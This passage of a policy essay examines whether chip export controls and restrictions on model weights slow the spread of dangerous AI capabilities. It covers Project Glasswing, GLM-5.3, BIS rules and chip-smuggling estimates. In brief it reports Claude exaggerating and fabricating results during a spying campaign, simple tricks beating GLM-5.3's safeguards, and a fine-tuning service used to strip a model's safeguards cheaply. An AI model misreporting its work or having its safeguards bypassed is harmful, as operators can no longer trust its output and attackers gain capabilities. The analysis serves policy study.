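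The Soviet example is weaker evidence than it looks. Missing skill explains only part of the four years, because the Soviets also had to produce their plutonium in a country wrecked by war. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives a cleaner example. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers could read all of Los Alamos's written records, yet their first two tests fizzled, partly because the designs were novel. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably won't stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that somebody willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

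Training a frontier model also takes skill of this kind, which is why a leaked paper on a new method doesn't turn its readers into a leading laboratory. But a model's weights are the finished product, so stealing them is more like stealing a bomb than stealing its blueprint, except that the thief can then make more copies at no cost.

Dennis makes a better comparison, to the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Then manufacturers built that skill into a machine, and now a laboratory buys the machine and trains people to press the right buttons. Weights are like that machine, because the developers' skill went into making them and users need much less skill of their own.

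How much human skill a model can replace depends on the task. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can do most of it. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, Woodward and Rogoyski report. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, but anyone with the hardware can download Kimi K3 and get that level of skill. Users still need some skill of their own. In a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, but the operators had to check its results because it exaggerated and made things up.

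Making a biological weapon leaves more for people to do. They have to get the materials and equipment, then work with living organisms by hand. A model can explain a procedure and suggest what went wrong, but the user still has to carry it out. It would be unwise to rely on this barrier for long, since good teachers help students largely by giving advice on what went wrong.

So tacit knowledge protects methods much better than it protects weights. A country trying to keep up with the frontier is at a serious disadvantage with only one stolen version, but that version is enough for someone who needs one dangerous model once.

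### What to do if the software will spread anyway

People who accept the copying argument draw quite different conclusions from it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, want the United States to stop trying to deny its models to foreigners. They were writing about the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 that Anthropic withhold its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

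Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a commercial model is "not enriched uranium". Hundreds of millions of people depend on such services, so cutting off access gives foreign governments and companies a reason to find other suppliers. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, advertised with a promise of borderless access. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

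That evidence doesn't prove much about the order. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so at most the order changed the model's release date and advertising. Nearly all of the growth on OpenRouter must have come before the order. Satellite navigation is a better precedent for their argument. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and afterwards it kept the power to deny the service in a crisis. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

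Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to keep its models available to the world and regulate them at home, instead of pursuing denial. They respond to the worry that regulation would give China the lead by noting that China already requires a security assessment before any public release, and that more than 700 models had gone through the filing process by the end of 2025. Regulation might well make American models safer, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that has already spread. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile user real advantages if its safeguards failed.

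Narayanan and Kapoor expect powerful capabilities to spread, and want governments to focus on resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They worry that non-proliferation creates a single point of failure. If a society relies entirely on a few companies keeping their models secret, it has no other defence when a model is stolen or a discovery makes training much cheaper. They also think non-proliferation hurts safety research, because only staff at a few companies would have full access to the best models.

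In practice, resilience means many ordinary measures. Companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen their orders, and governments would track dangerous materials. Schools, hospitals and power grids would get help finding and fixing weaknesses in their computers, and outside experts would earn rewards for reporting them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of these measures are worth having whatever happens with AI. They make an exception for the spread of open models and competition among developers, which they favour for now but admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

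The main historical argument for this view comes from computer security. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by improving their software and getting better at repairing it, and governments did not restrict computers. Programs that search for vulnerabilities far faster than any human have been free for years, and on the whole they have helped defenders, who can run them on their own systems first.

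It's less clear that this will hold for AI. Anthropic reported that an early version of its most advanced model found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. This helps defenders only if they can repair the software before attackers have a similar model. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI is already finding weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them, and a small hospital running old software may take years to do so. Pandemics are even harder to defend against, because a society can't fix its citizens' vulnerability to disease the way it can fix software.

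Resilience therefore takes time to build, and controls on chips or models might provide some of that time. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this in their follow-up essay, where they call chip export controls a modest intervention and say that restricting the most advanced models could help in the short run. But they think non-proliferation can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models are so close behind, and that gaining more would require governments to license models and restrict what researchers publish. They also concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience, even where nearly everyone agrees on the measures. This is a problem for their position, because a few months are of little use to a government that needs years to act.

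Mallaby agrees that nobody can recall downloaded weights, and concludes that governments should stop developers from releasing dangerous ones. He suggests a bargain like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons got help with nuclear power in return for not building bombs. The United States and China would together forbid powerful open models and supply AI to everyone else on safe terms. McGuire thinks parts of this could work, but notes that China joined the nuclear treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after it was signed.

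In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the encryption dispute and eventually returns to hardware. He writes that open weights "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", and that restricting them would push users towards unsupervised suppliers and hurt poorer countries most, since few of them can train their own models. He also argues that restrictions would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's own retraining service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents.

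So Gomes would let weights circulate and build the rules into the chips, under an international body loosely modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and report regularly to whoever licensed them. This would give inspectors something physical to check, but it brings back the difficulties of the uranium comparison, above all that a dangerous task may need little compute. Gomes would also apply the rules only to new chips, the approach governments took when they phased out leaded petrol. Much of the world's compute would therefore remain outside the scheme for some years, as would the laptops on which people already run compressed models.

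## The case that chip controls buy time

Even if dangerous capabilities are bound to spread, controlling chips could slow their spread. The delay would give governments and companies time to prepare for criminals and hostile states having models as good as today's best, though it helps only if someone uses it. This argument is easier to defend than the case for containment because it doesn't depend on any secret lasting for decades.

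### Why the leaders meet a danger first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out what happens as AI gets cheaper to train. In 2017, training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, because chips did more operations per dollar and researchers had found methods that needed fewer operations. If a developer spends *i* dollars, the chips turn that money into *h*(*i*) operations, and the training method turns the operations into a level of performance:

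*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

As *a* and *h* improve over time, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues imagine a leading laboratory, a medium-sized company and a private individual, each with a fixed budget. Some dangerous ability appears once a model is good enough. At first none of them can afford to train such a model. As training gets cheaper, the laboratory can afford it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the laboratory has known about the danger for longest and has a much better model, which it may be able to use to defend against the older ones.

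Chip controls limit how much compute a developer can buy. Pilz and colleagues don't calculate the resulting delay, but it can be roughly estimated. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach each capability about 2.1 years after the leader, and one with a hundredth would take about 4.2 years. (With 1/*k* of the leader's compute, the delay in years is log *k* / log 3.) Halving a rival's compute adds about seven and a half months to the delay, and smuggling that doubles it shortens the delay by the same amount.

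These figures assume that the rival learns every new method as soon as the leader does and always trains its own models. The gap may be wider in practice, because leaders keep some methods secret and have raised their spending faster than anyone else. But it closes at once if the leader's weights are stolen or published.

The lead is also less useful against some dangers than others. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost no room to improve and everyone else has caught up. If a dangerous ability levels off like this, the leader no longer has a better model to defend with, although it can still run more copies. In biology, even a much better model may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a very capable protein model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

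### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She was replying to the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She agrees with them about the danger but thinks the policy would become more invasive and less effective every year.

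Her reason is the access effect. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. A government that only wants to monitor the most advanced AI can still focus on a few huge clusters. But if it is worried about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, it can only delay that ability's spread.

Toner would use the buffer to prepare much the same defences as Narayanan and Kapoor would, along with stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Governments can also lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by anticipating it sooner. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun by 2025, because the companies' own tests showed that models were nearing this ability.

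Toner writes that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. That seems right, but limits on large clusters also affect small groups. A small group can get a dangerous model once a developer has trained and published one, so if a chip shortage delays the first developer willing to do that, the group has to wait too. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so American export controls may have delayed even criminals who would never have tried to buy Nvidia chips.

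Toner doesn't claim that this will work if AI improves so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also doesn't extend the argument to models that escape human control, since people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than they are.

### The Mythos head start

The only large trial of a buffer so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build attacks on them. Anthropic kept the model from the public so that defenders could repair their software first. The project restricted a model rather than chips, but it is good evidence of what people do with a head start.

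The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, judged it a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. They may both be right, because finding a flaw and carrying out a whole attack are different skills.

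Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (22 May 2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them as serious. People had checked 1,752 of those, and 1,587 were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

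By November the list of possible flaws had grown to 37,966, and Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Only 15 of those fixes came after early September. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six minor flaws, and had nine reports left to assess.

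VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and the count makes the results look worse than they are. It leaves out the repairs that partners made to their own code, and Mozilla alone made 271, more than the 217 counted. Most of the 37,966 were also unchecked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic's reviewers had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Still, 217 fixes in seven months is a poor result for software that much of the internet runs on.

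Within weeks of the first model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but OpenAI kept its weights private. The more important date for measuring the head start is August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

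Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic launched in June. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own scores, in which the two models were level at finding flaws, but GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent at exploiting them, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5.

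So defenders had between four and five months before anyone could download a roughly comparable model. That was less than Anthropic had expected. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, but the first open one appeared less than three months later.

### Too little time, badly used

Critics can fairly say that defenders wasted much of the four-month buffer, but this had more to do with a shortage of people than a shortage of time. Companies that used Claude Security, an Anthropic tool, to repair their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. If governments had paid for more maintainers and reviewers, defenders would have made many more repairs in the same four months.

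Money would help less with old equipment. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems stay unpatched for months or years, and that makers of industrial control software may have no access to models like Mythos. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning about networked cameras, door-entry panels and heating controls, which owners rarely patch and sometimes don't know they have. Replacing such devices takes years. Even with ordinary software, whoever finds a flaw customarily gives the developer 90 days before publishing it. If Mythos found a flaw on its first day and the developer took all 90 days, users had six to eight weeks to install the patch before GLM-5.3 came out.

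The buffer has also been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The threat from AI hacking also grows during that time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview exceeded that trend.

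A short buffer can still protect the systems that matter most. A hospital that can't replace an old scanner can disconnect it from the internet, and two-step logins help even without a patch. Attackers also need time to adapt. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a researcher who thought most criminals didn't yet have the skill to use AI on a large scale. It would be unwise to count on that for long, because by October hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike researchers cited in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

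### What denial does to the people denied

Export controls give the denied country a reason to make its own chips. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic maker such as Huawei. Huawei then has more money to improve its chips, and its customers' engineers learn to write software for them, which they might never have done if they could still buy Nvidia's. The United States could gain a few years and then lose all control over China's chip supply, much as it lost control over satellite navigation.

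Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build up its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, eight years before the controls. They also argue that if Chinese factories can already sell every AI chip they make, extra customers won't raise output much until the factories get better machines, which the United States and its allies also restrict. These replies show that the controls aren't the main cause of China's effort, but the controls could still have sped it up. Nobody can measure by how much, because we can't observe what China would have done without them.

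How much this drawback matters depends on what the delay is for. Amodei expects the critical period to come by 2030, so he can tolerate a Chinese chip industry that catches up later. But if dangerous capabilities keep arriving for decades, each will need its own buffer, and a policy that lengthens the first few buffers may leave no way to lengthen later ones.

Chip sellers also argue that China will supply other countries with whatever the United States refuses to sell them. Toner discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast after reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's chips. She agreed with her interviewer that China couldn't make the chips for such a deal, so the threat was empty, at least at that time.

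Denying access also hurts defenders. The 11 organisations that launched Glasswing alongside Anthropic were all based in the United States. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Ten days later, the government ordered it to cut foreigners off from its two best models. Even before that order, Anthropic had invited only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals it thought would probably need tools this good.

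Foreigners get some of the benefit, since a repair to Firefox protects a user in Jakarta as well as one in Ohio. But nobody in California will repair the software that a Brazilian power company wrote for itself. The company would have to scan its own code, which takes a good model and the chips to run it. The end of the buffer was partly good news for defenders like this, because they could now download GLM-5.3 too. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects.

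### Deciding whether a delay was worth it

Toner told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that people had agreed very little on what the export controls were for. Without an agreed goal, nobody can tell whether they are succeeding. If the goal is to buy time for defence, the first step is to estimate how much delay the controls caused. GLM-5.3 came out four to five months after Mythos Preview. It would probably have trailed Mythos somewhat even if Z.ai could have bought any chip it liked, so only the additional delay counts in favour of the controls.

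Decisions about releasing and exporting AI models can also affect that date. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks so that security partners could test it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Ding and Anderson report that by November, Tencent and Moonshot were removing some hacking abilities from their models before release, Alibaba had withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, and China's commerce ministry had drafted its own ban on exporting AI that could attack critical infrastructure. Any of these decisions could delay the spread of hacking tools, even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

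The next thing to measure is how fast defenders work. The share of exposed systems still open when attackers get the model is a better measure than the number of flaws found or patches written, because a patch protects only the people who install it. Suppose owners fix a tenth of the remaining systems each month. After four months 66 per cent are still open, and after eight months 43 per cent, so doubling the delay protects another 23 per cent of the systems. If owners fix only a hundredth each month, the same four extra months protect about 4 per cent. In that case, a government might do better to spend money on faster repairs than on a longer delay.

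Those gains would have to be weighed against the sales that chipmakers lost, any speeding up of China's chip industry, and the harm to people abroad who went without good models or the chips to run them.

The damage that the delay prevented is the hardest thing to estimate. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. Perhaps defenders fixed the flaws in time, or perhaps most were never much use to attackers. Researchers could learn more by comparing how often hackers broke into Glasswing's partners after August 2026 with how often they broke into similar organisations outside the project.

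## How well export controls have kept chips from China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US chip export rules, has changed them at least once a year since October 2022, often to close a gap in the previous version. Chinese companies still smuggle American chips, rent them abroad and buy Chinese ones, so the rules have not cut China off. It's harder to estimate how China's compute compares with what it would have had without the rules.

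### From the A100 to the H200

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were roughly as good at arithmetic as its A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese customers lawfully bought about 237,000 of them in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

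BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. It also limited performance density, roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area, so that buyers couldn't get around the rules by combining many smaller chips (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). Sellers now needed a licence to sell to about 40 countries, and to any company in the world with a Chinese parent.

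Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory. That makes it poor for training but good for inference (running models), where memory often matters more. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Measured by arithmetic power alone, they equal only 224,000 H100s, but according to ChinaTalk an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. A limit on total processing performance (TPP) therefore restricts training more than inference.

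In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences worldwide and capped sales to many countries, though a customer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule wasn't formally repealed until November 2026.

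In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, David Feith (2026) argues that officials opened a new gap when they stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed the earlier limits on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could then apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, the Nvidia chips that followed the H200, although its parent in China could not. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS announced that such sales needed a licence.

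American policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, after which China restricted imports of it. In December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China, as McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Under conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026, officials consider each application separately. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and the buyer has to screen out unauthorised remote users. By April no H200s had reached China. Feith suggests this was because some officials in Beijing wanted Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei, or because the laboratories were getting better chips by other routes.

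### What the November 2026 rule does

Through all of this, a Chinese company could apparently rent the chips that it couldn't buy, as long as they sat in somebody else's data centre. BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It works mainly through the companies that sell chips to data centres:

1. A company that wants to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States must first find out who uses the data centre and who owns those users.
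2. It adds up the compute that the data centre provides, or will provide, to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. Subsidiaries count too.
3. If the total is above 12 million TPP, the seller needs a licence, which BIS grants or refuses case by case.
4. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, the rule presumes that the seller knows it needs a licence.
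5. If a data centre takes on such customers after installing its chips, it needs permission itself, as National Law Review points out.

An H100 scores 15,832 TPP, so National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the 12 million limit at 758 H100s, or four racks of Nvidia's GB300, the latest Blackwell system. One of the newer Vera Rubin racks scores about 10 million, so two would exceed the limit.

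The limit still allows some training. Running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in 46 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4, would take five months, and the largest current runs would take far too long to be worth starting.

A Chinese company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run between buildings, because the rule counts data centres as one if a network joins them into a single pool. Inference is easier to divide, since a company could perhaps run separate copies of a model in many small, unconnected data centres, each below the limit. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have never been exported.

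Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Separately, all shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because BIS thinks chips are unusually likely to disappear there. Companies with American parents are exempt if they file monthly reports.

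BIS also announced that its 2023 rule had always covered any data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute, although nobody had enforced the rule that way for three years. BIS invited companies that had read the rule differently to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Smuggling

In November 2026 the server maker GIGABYTE confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre was its own. It traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer, who had received the rack lawfully as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Smugglers rarely need to steal chips because they can buy them through a company in a country where the sale is legal and then send them on.

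Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the total from known cases. The most thorough attempt is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. It estimates the total twice, once from each end of the smuggling route.

Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to about 530,000 H100s were smuggled into China. It started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists had described as missing or diverted in 2024 and 2025. It reduced that figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, based partly on detection rates of about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud.

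On the buying side, it estimated how many dealers sold restricted chips in China (38 to 150 in 2024) and how many chips each sold in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). It multiplied the two and added an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer, which gave a total of about 700,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China.

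The detection rate is close to a guess. The report allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent (60 in a footnote), and lowering the rate from 80 to 10 makes the seller-side estimate eight times larger. The two methods agree partly because they draw on some of the same newspaper investigations.

Other estimates are lower but compatible. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk puts the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers' sales. They differ mainly over which chips the smugglers moved. Epoch thinks about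 half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100.

Courts have confirmed only a small part of this. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

In the largest case, which is still an allegation, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people in March 2026 with diverting servers to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes two figures in the indictment. An intermediary company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years, but prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China, within a few weeks in spring 2025.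 They also accuse the defendants of using replica servers to fool inspectors.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China or may be somewhere Nvidia didn't look. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating, and on 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

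These two unproven cases account for about 250,000 of the 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversions. Epoch AI discounts both, but if they failed in court, the estimate from the selling side would fall sharply, and the total would depend mostly on reporters' conversations with Chinese dealers.

Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on prosecutors or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and many servers contain no AI chips. But if the $3.2 billion gap were all smuggled AI servers, at the prices in the Supermicro case they would contain about 180,000 H100-equivalents, through Malaysia alone.

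Public documents record much less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These figures count only sales where somebody named the chip in writing, which a careful smuggler would avoid. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers whose papers described them as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

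CNAS calculated that just three reported smuggling cases likely made a total profit of about $140 million, more than double what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. It recommended a larger enforcement budget, rewards for informants and chips with a way to verify that they aren't in China.

Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion of trade. Epoch's central estimate is that they moved 660,000 H100-equivalents in two years, which would cost nearly $12 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case. Investigators discovered some of this trade, but mostly after the chips had gone. Amodei's larger claim, that nobody could hide $100 billion, still looks right.

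### Renting chips abroad

In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models' weights home, which meant the chips could stay in Malaysia.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100-equivalents in other countries, more than they get from any other source. This is its least certain figure, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as a large cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and multiplied the total to allow for unknown ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate. It expects rented chips to make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, 2026,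 *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use chips in overseas data centres for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. That doesn't seem right, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and engineers can carry the rest on hard drives.

Some of the equipment came from Inspur, a large Chinese technology company that the United States blacklisted in March 2023. From April 2024 to February 2026, its American subsidiary, Aivres, exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia, much of it containing Blackwell chips, according to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. The buyers included data centres that serve Alibaba and ByteDance. Aivres appears to have used several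 loopholes in the law.

There were serious reasons not to restrict chip rental. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that rental lets American officials see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps customers for American suppliers and preserves leverage for later. A government can have a rented chip switched off, but not a smuggled one. However, this leverage is only useful if the government eventually uses it, and a customer keeps any model it has trained before then.

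### Chips made in China

American law has little control over chips that Chinese companies design, make and sell in China, but it can restrict the imported machines and parts used to make them.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic power of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

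The Institute for Progress, which Feith cites, expects considerably less, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or about 210,000 to 550,000 H100s. The highest figure is therefore about four times the lowest, though Huawei is far behind Nvidia in all of them. All of them may be too high, because they rate chips by their specifications, and Huawei's software makes worse use of the hardware than Nvidia's does.

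Even so, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has passed Nvidia on paper as the leading source of compute in China, because Nvidia's official exports to China paused after the H20 ban. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

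High-bandwidth memory is what holds Huawei back most for now. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for its 2026 chips will come from:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

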